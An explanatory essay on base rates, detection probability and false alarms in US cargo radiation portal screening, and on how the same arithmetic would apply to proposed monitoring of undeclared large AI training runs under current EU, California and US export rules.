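# Base rates and false alarms in cargo radiation screening and in the detection of unauthorised AI training runs

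## The two screening problems and their vocabulary

Cargo radiation screening routinely checks freight for the gamma rays and neutrons that smuggled nuclear material might emit. In the United States, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) scans nearly every arriving container. The detection of unauthorised AI training runs is newer and still mostly a proposal. A training run is the computation that creates an AI model. Under these proposals, a regulator or treaty body would search data from chips, cloud companies or electricity meters for signs that someone is carrying out a very large run without declaring it or getting permission.

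Cargo radiation screening and the detection of unauthorised AI training runs are both searches for something rare. The base rate is the share of screened items that are violations. At ports it is so close to zero that nearly every alarm comes from harmless cargo, and the inspection system has developed around that fact. Do the false-alarm limits at ports also apply to detecting training runs? The same mathematics governs both, but a container spends about 20 seconds in front of a detector, while a large training run lasts weeks or months. The false alarms also have very different sources, such as a pallet of radioactive tiles in one case and a data centre doing lawful work in the other.

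### A container's path through a US port

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began deploying radiation detectors at ports of entry in October 2002, according to *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2006) by GAO, the audit office of Congress. *United States Customs and Border Protection's Radiation Portal Monitors at Seaports* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2013) reports that CBP screened about 24.3 million containers in fiscal year 2011, or some 66,000 a day. It also lists 444 detectors at seaports, enough to cover all containerised cargo at the 22 busiest. Other estimates are lower. *Detection of Radioactive Material Entering National Ports* (Dalal and Han, 2010) gives 57,000 containers a day, and *Analysis of the Frequency and Detectability of Objects Resembling Nuclear/Radiological Threats* (Henderson, 2019) gives about 50,000.

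Customs officers can enforce drug laws well enough by checking a sample of vehicles. Geelhood, Ely and colleagues argue in *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings* that nuclear material is different, because so few shipments would ever carry it and stopping each one matters so much. Officers therefore need to check every vehicle, quickly enough not to hold up trade. The targets are weapons-grade plutonium, highly enriched uranium, and strong radioactive sources that could go into a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters contamination without a nuclear explosion.

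Officials first analyse the customs documents, and then the container goes through a radiation portal monitor, a drive-through detector with panels beside the lane. The truck drives through at four to five miles an hour, which takes about 20 seconds. The panels contain a plastic that flashes when a gamma ray strikes it, and the electronics count the flashes every tenth of a second and sort them by energy. In the procedure that Dalal and Han describe, the system did not use most of this detail. It compared the highest total count of the passage with a preset number. CBP has since changed the settings. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016) reported that the revised portals detect threats better and alarm much less often on harmless material.

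If the alarm sounds, the container goes to secondary inspection. Staff pull it out of traffic, typically confirm the alarm with another portal, and use instruments that can identify the isotope giving off the radiation. Slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory describe this stage as slower and lower in throughput, followed by a "final resolution". CBP also keeps science officers on call at all hours to interpret detector data.

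A container that does not set off the portal is normally released, so Geelhood and colleagues want the portal to have a very high chance of catching a real threat. They accept a fair number of false alarms in return, because secondary inspection can usually clear them in a modest time. But secondary inspections need staff, and Henderson puts the ceiling on them at a few percent of containers, noting that cargo security schemes have typically aimed to flag no more than about 3%. At 57,000 containers a day, 3% is 1,710 secondary inspections. Hand searches are rarer still. Dalal and Han cite a newspaper report that the port of Los Angeles received around 12,000 containers a day in 2004 and inspected 43 of them by hand, about one in 280.

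### What a training run is

A modern AI model uses a very long list of numbers, called parameters, to turn inputs into outputs. Training starts with useless values for these parameters and improves them by repetition. Thousands of chips each run a share of a batch of data through the model and calculate how every parameter should change to reduce the errors. The chips then exchange their results, combine them into a single adjustment, apply it, and start on the next batch. Because no chip can run far ahead of the others, the whole installation alternates between computing and exchanging data, about once a second in a large run. This rhythm is called the run's iteration cadence.

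*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes runs in which hundreds or thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months and make thousands or millions of such adjustments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets the lower limit for "large-scale" computing at thousands of chips for multiple months. Both proposals deliberately exclude smaller jobs, partly because policing them would mean watching people's personal computers.

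Laws measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. For example, 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common data-centre type in 2023 and 2024, would together perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second if each sustained 4 × 10^14, about 40% of its peak. At that rate, a run would reach 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^26 in a little under five months, though newer chips would take less time.

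The chips used for training also do other work, most importantly inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers for users. Scientific simulations can occupy large clusters too. A detector of training runs has to distinguish training from these other uses, either from the outside or with whatever access the chips' owner allows.

### The data that might reveal a run

Many AI developers rent their computing power from cloud companies, which already hold much of this information. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used interviews and published privacy policies to establish what these providers record. Providers have customers' names, billing addresses, payment details and the internet addresses from which they log in. They know which hardware a customer ordered and for how many hours, because the bill depends on it. They also track a cluster's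 power use and the traffic between its machines to keep the service running properly. Heim and colleagues rate the customer details as easy to fake and the billing records as very difficult or impossible to alter. Providers do not normally see customers' code and data, which they design their services not to inspect.

The chips also produce telemetry, routine readings of how busy the processor cores are, how fast memory is working, temperature and power draw. Some providers collect it, and others could with existing tools. Shavit proposes that the chip's built-in software also save an occasional snapshot of the model's parameters, which an inspector could later check against the developer's record of the run. Baker and colleagues propose adding devices outside the chip, including taps on the network cables and power meters in the data centre.

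A power meter at the facility provides much less information, just a single power reading over time. It reveals nothing about a customer's code, but may show the iteration cadence if it samples fast enough. Grid data are less detailed still. A utility or grid operator records how much electricity a site or district draws, often averaged over many minutes. Because this requires no cooperation from anyone inside the data centre, grid data are the only source on this list that could point to an undeclared facility.

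Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' workloads, although they have the technical means to do so.

### Four outcomes of a test

Any screening test that ends in "alarm" or "no alarm" has four possible outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials check a portal by hiding a radioactive test source in 100 of 10,000 containers and sending all 10,000 through it.

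| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Test source inside | 90 (detections) | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless cargo | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 (correct clearances) | 9,900 |

The detection probability is the chance that a real violation sets off an alarm, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the chance that a harmless item sets one off, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2% per container. A false-alarm rate means little without its unit, because 2% per container, 2% per hour of monitoring and 2% per data centre can produce very different numbers of false alarms.

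Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and neither percentage measures it. In the table, precision is 90 out of 288, or about 31%. It is that high only because the testers hid a source in one out of every hundred containers, and smuggled sources are far rarer than that in real cargo.

The alarm threshold is the reading above which the alarm sounds. An operator who lowers it catches more sources but also stops more harmless cargo. In the example, a lower setting might find 97 of the 100 sources and cause 990 false alarms. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect, and Geelhood and colleagues describe how this happens in practice. Some ordinary goods are naturally slightly radioactive, so ports raise the threshold to keep them from setting off the alarm. This lowers the detection probability for every vehicle, including those that carry no such goods. Only a measurement that better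 separates harmless cargo from cargo containing a source can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

For training runs, the top row of the table would hold unauthorised runs, and the bottom row would hold all other work run on large clusters. Whether a run is unauthorised depends on the law.

### What "unauthorised" means in December 2026

At present, an "unauthorised" training run mostly means an undeclared one, and only some jurisdictions require declaration. No European Union, US federal or California law requires developers to get permission before starting a training run above a certain size.

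The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers for breaches. The duties apply to companies that put models on the European market. These companies may train models above the threshold, but they break the law if they fail to notify the Commission.

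California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists four duties: to publish a safety framework, to post a report before releasing a new model to others, to send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and to report critical safety incidents. The state's Attorney General enforces them through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). None of the four requires a company to announce that it has begun a run, so if a monitor detected a 10^26 run in California, the company would have these duties but would not necessarily be in breach of them.

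For a time the US government came closer to asking for that announcement. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned runs, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Cloud companies were also to identify foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model, as Heim and colleagues explain. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in June 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, states that cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share that information with the government.

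That changed in part on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence, and everyone in the chain must investigate who owns the customer. The stated aim is to keep those companies from training advanced models on American chips.

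However, the rule requires licences for chips and hosting, not for training runs. It applies equally to a Chinese company that only runs finished models, with an exception for commercial recommender systems such as those in online shops. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating of chip speed. An H100 rates a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, they would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule covers installations far too small for a frontier run. Tan describes a Shanghai start-up that rented around 2,300 newer Nvidia chips through a data centre in Indonesia, which was legal when Tan wrote in May 2026. By similar arithmetic, that rental is roughly seven times the threshold.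 Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Rules that would forbid a run exist only as proposals. SB 1047 came closest to becoming law; the California Legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have barred developers from starting to train a covered model until they had built the means to shut it down fully and had written a safety and security protocol. Shavit's framework could support a reporting requirement, an outright ban, or a system in which dangerous runs need prior approval. Baker and colleagues consider international agreements under which states would have to show that they had described their declared computing accurately and had no large-scale undeclared computing.

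The choice among these changes what a detector has to do. If an agreement banned every run above some size, recognising a run of that size would establish a violation, but under a reporting or approval rule it would not. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. A declared run and an undeclared one can also be physically identical, so the monitor would have to recognise the run, estimate its size, and then look for it in a register. Every lawful run missing from that register because of a clerical error would count as an alarm.

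## Why rare targets make most alarms false

In the invented portal test, where one container in a hundred held a source, 31% of the alarms were real. Bayes' rule gives the equivalent figure for any other base rate. Because sources are much rarer in ordinary cargo, almost all of the alarms from even a good detector are false.

### Bayes' rule for an alarm

Write b for the base rate, d for the detection probability and f for the false-alarm rate. Of all the containers that pass through a portal, a share b × d carry a violation and set off the alarm. Another share, (1 − b) × f, are harmless and set it off anyway. Every alarm comes from one of these two groups, so dividing the first share by the second gives the odds that an alarm is real:

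odds after an alarm = b / (1 − b) × d / f

The fraction b / (1 − b) is the prior odds, the odds of a violation before any measurement. The fraction d / f is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a violation is to set off an alarm than a harmless item is. In the invented test, the prior odds were 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio was 90% divided by 2%, or 45. Multiplying the two gives odds of 45 to 99 after an alarm, so 45 out of 144 alarms, or 31%, come from violations. Dalal and Han use the same relation to compare any two kinds of cargo, with the portal's full set of counts in place of a simple alarm.

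Precision follows from the same two groups:

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When violations are very rare, true alarms add almost nothing to the total number of alarms, and precision is close to b × d / f, where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. If the target becomes ten times rarer, precision falls to a tenth unless the likelihood ratio, d / f, becomes ten times higher. Nearly all the room for improvement is in the false-alarm rate, because raising d from 90% to 100% increases the ratio by only a ninth, while f can in principle fall a thousandfold.

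The absence of an alarm is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is (1 − d) / (1 − f), about 0.1 in the invented test, so a container that raises no alarm is about a tenth as likely to hold a source as it was before screening.

### A year of containers

This example assumes a false-alarm rate of 1% per container, one illicit container a year, and a 90% probability of detection. The traffic figure is from Dalal and Han (2010), who put it at 57,000 containers a day, which comes to 20.8 million a year.

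At a false alarm rate of 1%, harmless containers set off about 208,000 alarms a year, or 570 a day. The single illicit container sets off 0.9 alarms a year on average, so about one alarm in 231,000 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the whole country could have only 0.9 false alarms a year, or one for every 23 million containers.

The assumption of one illicit container a year is the least certain of the three. This table shows how the share of alarms that are real depends on that number, with detection still at 90%.

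| Illicit containers a year | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.1% | False-alarm rate 0.01% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 231,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 10 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 230 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 24 |

Even with a hundred times more smuggling and a hundred times fewer false alarms, 23 alarms out of 24 would be false.

The portal scan still changes the odds substantially. Before the scan, a given container has a 1 in 20.8 million chance of being the illicit one. That chance rises to 1 in 231,000 if the alarm sounds and falls to about 1 in 206 million if it does not. A container that sets off the alarm is therefore almost 900 times as likely to be illicit as one that does not.

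### How often illicit or contaminated cargo turns up

The main international record of nuclear smuggling is the Incident and Trafficking Database of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which 145 states report voluntarily. They reported 4,626 incidents between 1993 and the end of 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency considers 359 of these definitely or probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, and 3,147 definitely or probably unconnected. It could not determine the intent behind the other 1,120.

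States reported 236 incidents involving radioactive material to the IAEA in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the agency attributes the increase to retrospective reporting. Of the 2024 incidents, IAEA (2025) classed three as likely trafficking or malicious use and 21 as undetermined. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that most seizures of material that could go into a weapon involved grams, and that the last of the few involving kilograms was in 1994.

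The 359 incidents over 33 years average about eleven a year worldwide, across all settings, including thefts from trucks and attempted sales. Even if all eleven had arrived at US ports in containers, which is a far too generous assumption, the portals in the example would produce about ten real alarms a year and 208,000 false ones, so one alarm in 21,000 would be real. If all the undetermined incidents were also trafficking, about one in 5,200 would be real.

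These are only the incidents that states discovered and chose to report, and the number of successful sales is unknown. But for real alarms to equal false ones, US ports would have to receive about 231,000 illicit containers a year, far more than undiscovered smuggling could plausibly account for. The IAEA also estimates that 20 million shipments of radioactive material travel for peaceful purposes every year, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), so even a detector that recognised man-made radioactive material perfectly would mostly find lawful consignments.

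In the summer of 2025, CBP's screening did detect contamination with caesium-137, a man-made isotope with industrial and medical uses, in food containers at Los Angeles, Long Beach, Houston, Savannah, Norfolk, Elizabeth and Miami. The Trucker's *Border Patrol discovers radioactive material in food shipment containers* quotes the agency's announcement. CBP alerted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which measured about 68 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per kilogram in frozen shrimp from the Indonesian company PT Bahari Makmur Sejati. The FDA later found 732 becquerels per kilogram in a sample of cloves from another Indonesian company. Both readings were below 1,200, the level at which FDA guidance calls for intervention.

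Accounts differ on how much got through. Food Safety News' *Indonesian officials say radioactive containers for shrimp were result of accident* (2025) reports that some shipments reached the market and that sellers had to recall them. The FDA says that nothing that set off an alarm or tested positive entered US commerce. It says the recalls were a precaution against insanitary conditions at the company, and that tests had not confirmed contamination in any product on sale.

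According to Antara News' *Indonesia guarantees safety of US-bound shrimp, spices* (2026), the contamination came from a smelter on an industrial estate in Banten province, where radioactive material hidden in scrap metal vaporised and spread through the air to the surrounding area. No smuggler was involved. Whether the port alarms were false depends on the target. They were false alarms in a search for weapons material, but detections in a search for radioactive material that has escaped regulation. The base rate for the second search has to include such accidents as well as smuggling.

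The discovery also changed the odds for one small group of containers. PT Bahari Makmur Sejati sent about 12 million pounds of shrimp to US ports in July and August 2025, according to trade records that Newsday cites. At 15 tonnes a container, the average load of Indonesia's later certified shrimp exports, that is roughly 360 containers, or one in ten thousand of those arriving in the country over the two months. Suppose that one in a hundred of the company's containers was contaminated, and keep the 90% and 1% from the example. The prior odds are 1 to 99, the likelihood ratio is 90, and 48% of alarms from this group would be real. The same portal with the same settings has a precision of 4 in a million for general traffic. (The 90% may be too high for contamination this weak.)

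Since 31 October 2025 the FDA has required a certificate that shrimp and spices from the affected regions are free of caesium-137. Antara News reports that Indonesian authorities certified 6,291 containers of shrimp and 1,235 of spices up to September 2026, and that US regulators rejected none. This is reassuring about the certificates, but 7,526 clean containers are too few to establish a very low base rate. If one certified container in 2,500 had been contaminated, and US inspectors would have caught every one, they would still have had a 5% chance of finding none. That rate of contamination is more than 8,000 times the base rate in the example.

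### The base-rate argument against screening

Critics of screening for rare targets reason roughly as follows:

1. The target is so rare that almost everything screened is harmless.
2. The false-alarm rate cannot fall far enough to make up for this, so nearly every alarm is false.
3. People treat an alarm as a finding of guilt.
4. Screening therefore fails, because it mostly punishes the innocent.

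Meehl and Rosen (1955) made an early version of this argument about clinical psychology in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They argued that a test that sorts patients into diagnoses by their scores is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rates alone. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* describes a confusion that Meehl and Rosen had noticed among other psychologists, who tended to equate the chance that a patient with a disorder shows a certain sign with the chance that a patient who shows the sign has the disorder. The equivalent mistake at a port would be to conclude that 90% of a portal's alarms are threats because the portal catches 90% of threats.

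Meehl and Rosen's standard is hard to meet in container screening. An official who released every container without looking would be right about all but one of the 20.8 million in the example, while the portal would be wrong about 208,000. Vrieze's *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* calls the share of correct decisions the hit rate. The portal's hit rate is 99% and the official's is 99.999995%, so ports should switch the portals off if the hit rate is all that matters.

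The same problem arises in computer security, where the main concern is how false alarms affect the person who receives them. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office network that writes a million log entries a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten entries. If every ten entries are treated as one event, the network produces 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. A detector that caught both break-ins and gave a false alarm on 1 in 100,000 events would produce about one false alarm a day, so two in three alarms would be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would produce about a hundred false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

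Axelsson expected the person in charge to stop responding well before that point. There were no experiments on this in computer security, so Axelsson used evidence from the control rooms of power stations, paper mills and ships, and took it to mean that most operators lose faith in a device when half its alarms are false. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what an intrusion detector can do, and that some types of detector were still far from the rate they needed.

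The US National Research Council applied this argument to employee screening in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, taking a fairly accurate lie-detector test. If the examiners set the threshold to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 loyal employees also fail. Raising the threshold reduces that number to about 40, but eight of the ten spies pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees.

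The argument holds only partly for cargo. The IAEA's figures make the rarity of the target hard to dispute, though this needs separate checking for training runs because there are far fewer large data centres than containers. The limit on the false-alarm rate is an empirical matter that depends on what causes the alarms. CBP attributes the vast majority of radiation detections in sea cargo to natural sources in goods such as fertiliser, ceramics and concrete. The argument fails at ports when it equates an alarm with a finding of guilt, since an alarm only sends the container to secondary inspection.

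### What an alarm has to justify

An alarm only has to be reliable enough to justify the next check. A 1 in 231,000 chance of finding smuggled material is far too low to justify seizing a shipment, but it may justify spending a few minutes identifying an isotope. In the caesium case, the port alarms led to laboratory tests, and the FDA blocked the company's products only after a test had confirmed the isotope.

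This reply works as long as a more exact check exists and is easy to carry out. Inspectors can check a cargo container by opening it. A failed polygraph is harder to resolve because no simple follow-up test can establish that someone is not a spy, and the employee may remain under suspicion for a long time. Data centres could resemble either case, depending on what their owners let inspectors see.

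The reply doesn't resolve Axelsson's worry about operators, because somebody still has to carry out the next check properly every time. At the precision in the container example, an officer who resolves ten alarms a day, 230 days a year, would meet a real threat about once a century. Routine work alone would lead officers to expect alarms to come from harmless goods such as tiles and cat litter, though tests with hidden sources can keep them alert.

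Operators can also choose a response between ignoring an alarm and acting on it at once. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma in computer security, where responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait before acting on a signal.

Whether a check is worth making depends on its cost and on the harm it could prevent. Let p be the probability that a container holds a violation, given everything known about it, including whether the alarm sounded. Let H be the harm if a violation gets through, and C the cost of one inspection. Assume for now that an inspection always finds what is there. Inspecting costs C whatever the container holds. Releasing it costs nothing if it is harmless and H if it is not, which averages p × H. Inspecting is therefore the cheaper choice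 when

p × H > C

or, put another way, when p is greater than C / H. If inspections find only a share s of violations, the left side becomes s × p × H.

Under Dalal and Han's more general rule, each kind of mistake has its own loss, and the operator chooses the classification with the lowest expected loss. If all mistakes were equally bad, the operator would flag a container as a threat only when a threat was the most probable explanation. With 4 real alarms in a million, it never would be, so the port would release every container, as it would under Meehl and Rosen's standard. The case for portals therefore depends on a miss being far worse than an unnecessary inspection.

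Suppose an inspection costs $500, including staff time and the delay to the cargo. After an alarm, p is 1 in 231,000, so inspection pays if a miss would cause more than about $116 million of harm. When a container passes without an alarm, p is 1 in 206 million, and inspection pays only if the harm would exceed $103 billion. If the harm would fall between those two amounts, the cheapest policy is to inspect the containers that set off the alarm and release the rest.

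Suppose a strong radioactive source used in a city would cause $1 billion in harm, an invented figure. Inspecting every alarm costs $104 million a year and prevents an average of $900 million in harm, even though almost all the inspections find nothing. Inspecting the other 20.6 million containers would cost another $10.3 billion and prevent only $100 million more.

The calculation changes for a nuclear weapon, because the harm is much greater and the base rate is presumably much lower. With the harm set at $1 trillion and the other assumptions unchanged, including 90% detection, which is optimistic for a weapon that may be shielded, inspecting every alarm pays for itself if smugglers would send a weapon through US ports more often than about once in 8,700 years. Inspecting every container, whether or not it sets off an alarm, pays for itself only if they would send one more often than about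 once in ten years. Nobody knows the true frequency, and it depends partly on whether smugglers expect inspections. But inspecting only the containers that set off alarms makes sense across the very wide range between those two frequencies, even though almost every alarm is false at either end of it.

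## Random false alarms and alarms from harmless sources

Almost every portal alarm is false, but some false alarms are much harder to clear than others. A statistical false alarm comes from random fluctuation and usually disappears when officers scan the container again. A nuisance alarm comes from a real signal with a harmless or lawful source, such as a truckload of tiles, and it returns on every scan. *Data-based Considerations in Portal Radiation Monitoring of Cargo Vehicles* (Weier, O'Brien and colleagues, 2004) makes the same division, though it mentions only naturally radioactive goods as a cause of nuisance alarms. The IAEA's *Detection of radioactive materials at borders* (2002) calls random alarms "false" and nuisance alarms "innocent". It defines "real" alarms as those from radioactive material that someone is smuggling or that has left regulatory control by accident, which includes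 the caesium alarms of 2025.

### How a gross-count threshold works

A portal compares the total number of gamma rays it detects, called the gross count, with a threshold. The gross count includes background radiation from the ground, the concrete of the roadway and outer space, which reaches the panels even when the lane is empty. The portal measures this background between vehicles and keeps adjusting the threshold to it. One fixed threshold would not suit every port, because the background at the port with the most natural radiation can be nine times that at the port with the least, according to the *Nuclear Smuggling Detection and Deterrence FY 2018 Data Analysis Annual Report* (2019) from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL). ORNL analyses readings from portals that the United States has helped other countries to install.

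Gamma rays arrive at random moments, so the count varies from one second to the next even when nothing in the lane changes. These counts follow the Poisson distribution, so their standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, is the square root of the average. If the background averages 1,000 counts a second, as in the IAEA's example of a typical detector, the standard deviation is about 32. A reading of 1,030 is therefore normal, while a reading of 1,100 or more occurs by chance about once in a thousand seconds.

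The table below applies this to the earlier example of 20.8 million containers a year, with each container read once for one second. The tile load adds 500 counts, about the median for alarms at the vehicle portals in ORNL's data, and the smuggled source adds 200.

| Alarm threshold | Random alarms | Chance that the tiles set off the alarm | Chance that the source sets off the alarm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
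| 1,100 | 20,000 a year | nearly 100% | 99.8% |
| 1,150 | 40 a year | nearly 100% | 93% |
| 1,200 | 1 a century | nearly 100% | 50% |
| 1,600 | practically none | 0.5% | practically zero |

Raising the threshold from 1,100 to 1,200 eliminates nearly all random alarms, but the tiles still trigger alarms. A threshold of 1,600 lets through both the tiles and the smuggled source.

A second scan works better against random alarms than a higher threshold. With the threshold at 1,100, only about 20 of the 20,000 containers that set off a random alarm would set off another on an independent second scan. The smuggled source would set off the alarm on both scans more than 99% of the time. Raising the threshold to 1,150 would leave twice as many random alarms as a second scan and catch the source less often. Neither method helps with alarms caused by the tiles.

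The truck blocks some of the background radiation, mostly gamma rays coming up from the roadway, so any radiation from the cargo adds to a lower starting level than the one the portal measured in the empty lane. If a truck reduces the background from 1,000 counts to 900, the smuggled source brings the average reading to 1,100 instead of 1,200. With a threshold of 1,150, its chance of setting off the alarm falls from 93% to about 7%. Geelhood and colleagues warn that many commercial portals ignored this effect, and that carrying a test source through an empty lane does not reproduce it.

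Harmless loads vary in radioactivity, so a higher threshold removes some of the alarms they cause. In a field trial by the IAEA and the Austrian government, raising the alarm level from 1.2 to 1.4 times the background cut these alarms from 1% of trucks to 0.1%. The IAEA judged that the portals would still catch illicit shipments at that level, including a small unshielded caesium source. By its conversion, 1.4 times the background is about 14 standard deviations above it, whereas a threshold 4 standard deviations above the background is enough to keep random alarms below 1 in 10,000.

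Geelhood and colleagues needed an even larger margin when they tested a gross-count alarm on records of real traffic. To reach the false-alarm rate they wanted, they had to set the threshold 18.5 standard deviations above the background. At that setting, the portal had only a 23% chance of detecting a source that added 2,000 counts a second at its closest point. Almost all of that margin was there to let harmless cargo through. (An alarm that also used the energy of the gamma rays did far better.)

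### What sets off alarms at ports

In sea cargo, the usual cause is naturally occurring radioactive material (NORM). ORNL lists ceramics, fertiliser and many abrasives among the bulk goods that contain enough of it to set off alarms. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2014) gives a longer list of materials that can be radioactive, including camera lenses, Brazil nuts, bulk tobacco, sheep's wool and gas lantern mantles. Many are only very slightly radioactive, but several tonnes together can exceed an alarm threshold.

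Baciak, Sandness and colleagues (2011), in *Analysis of International Commodity Shipping Data and the Shipment of NORM*, counted naturally radioactive cargo in the shipping records for US imports in 2006. They found more than 225,000 containers of ceramics, about 59,000 of granite and 5,763 of fertiliser, though some of the fertiliser was purely nitrogen-based and would not set off alarms. Cat litter is a well-known cause of alarms inside the United States, but very little arrived by sea. The records showed only 26 containers of bentonite, the clay in most American cat litter, because the United States and Canada produce so much of their own.

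HSToday's *Improving the Efficiency of Port Detection Systems Without Compromising Effectiveness* puts the share of containers with enough NORM to trigger an alarm at 2 to 4%, or 400,000 to 800,000 containers a year in the United States. Its author co-founded a company that sells a remedy for nuisance alarms. ORNL's measured rates are lower. In the year to September 2018, 1.66% of passages through seaport portals set off an alarm, compared with 0.33% at road crossings and 0.04% at airports. These are averages for the sites abroad that shared their data, and rates at individual sites ranged from almost zero to more than 3%, depending on the cargo.

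The best evidence for US ports comes from the settings change CBP began in 2014. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported that alarm rates fell by an average of 78% at seaports and 44% at land crossings, which meant over 230,000 fewer alarms a year. If the overall reduction was between those percentages, the same portals had previously produced roughly 300,000 to 520,000 alarms a year. That fits the lower part of HSToday's range better than the upper part, and the whole range is now out of date for ports with the new settings.

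Geelhood and colleagues found that most false alarms in their data were nuisance alarms, with systematic causes such as NORM, patients and legal shipments. A rough calculation supports this. The IAEA suggests that a busy portal should produce no more than one random alarm per 10,000 passages. If the portals in ORNL's data just met that standard, random fluctuation would explain about 1 in 166 alarms at seaports, 1 in 33 at road crossings and 1 in 4 at airports. Real signals would explain the rest.

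HSToday describes a 2013 trial at Antwerp in which over 125,000 cargo transits went through three detection systems in a row, and 2,359 set off all three. NORM caused 2,348 of these alarms, and medical isotopes caused the other 11. Nine common commodities accounted for more than 85% of the NORM loads. The trial cannot show how common random alarms were, because requiring all three systems to alarm filtered out nearly all of them.

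Some false alarms come from real radiation outside the container. X-ray scanners near a portal can set it off, and at one site ORNL describes, extra shielding reduced the alarms from about six a day to 0.3 or fewer. A strongly radioactive load in one lane can also trigger alarms in the lanes beside it. A repeated measurement removes an error only if the cause is absent the second time, so rescanning the container in the same place may produce the same alarm, but scanning it elsewhere clears the alarm.

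### Look-alikes and lawful shipments

Some nuisance alarms come from cargo such as tiles, which emit gamma rays but contain none of the material that officers are searching for. Others come from licensed shipments of medical or industrial isotopes, which are among the materials the portal is meant to detect. DHS OIG's *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance of Radiation Portal* (2022) lists industrial and medical radionuclides among the threats. A perfect instrument could distinguish tiles from caesium-137, but it could not distinguish a licensed caesium source from a stolen one, because both emit the same radiation.

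The strength of the signal also does not separate harmless sources from dangerous ones. ORNL notes that a patient recently treated with a radioactive drug can emit orders of magnitude more gamma radiation than some threats. Patients are a common cause of alarms among pedestrians and car passengers, and officers can usually resolve those alarms by asking the person to step away from the vehicle.

Sea cargo contains far more ordinary goods that can set off a radiation alarm than lawful shipments of radioactive material. Baciak and colleagues found 565 containers of declared radioactive material in the 2006 records and another 161 of uranium ore, which arrived on seven voyages. Together these average about two containers a day for the whole country, compared with roughly 800 a day of ceramics, granite and fertiliser. Not every container in either group would set off a portal, but two a day is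 few enough for officers to examine the papers closely.

Shipping documents help with both groups, in different ways. For a look-alike, officers can use the manifest to work out what radiation to expect and compare that with their instrument readings. *Elevated Readings and Cs-137 Detected in Cargo Containers* (2021) describes three containers that set off a portal in Malaysia in February 2011. The manifest listed zinc ore. Most of the key isotopes that officials identified were natural ones consistent with such ore, but caesium-137 became their main concern because the ore could not account for it.

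This works only if officers make the comparison properly. At one site, ORNL found that operators were attributing alarms to NORM more often than it expected, including for goods that should not have contained any. Even a correct manifest does not rule out a threat, because radiation from harmless cargo can hide one packed inside it. The National Research Council's *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals* (2011) calls this masking.

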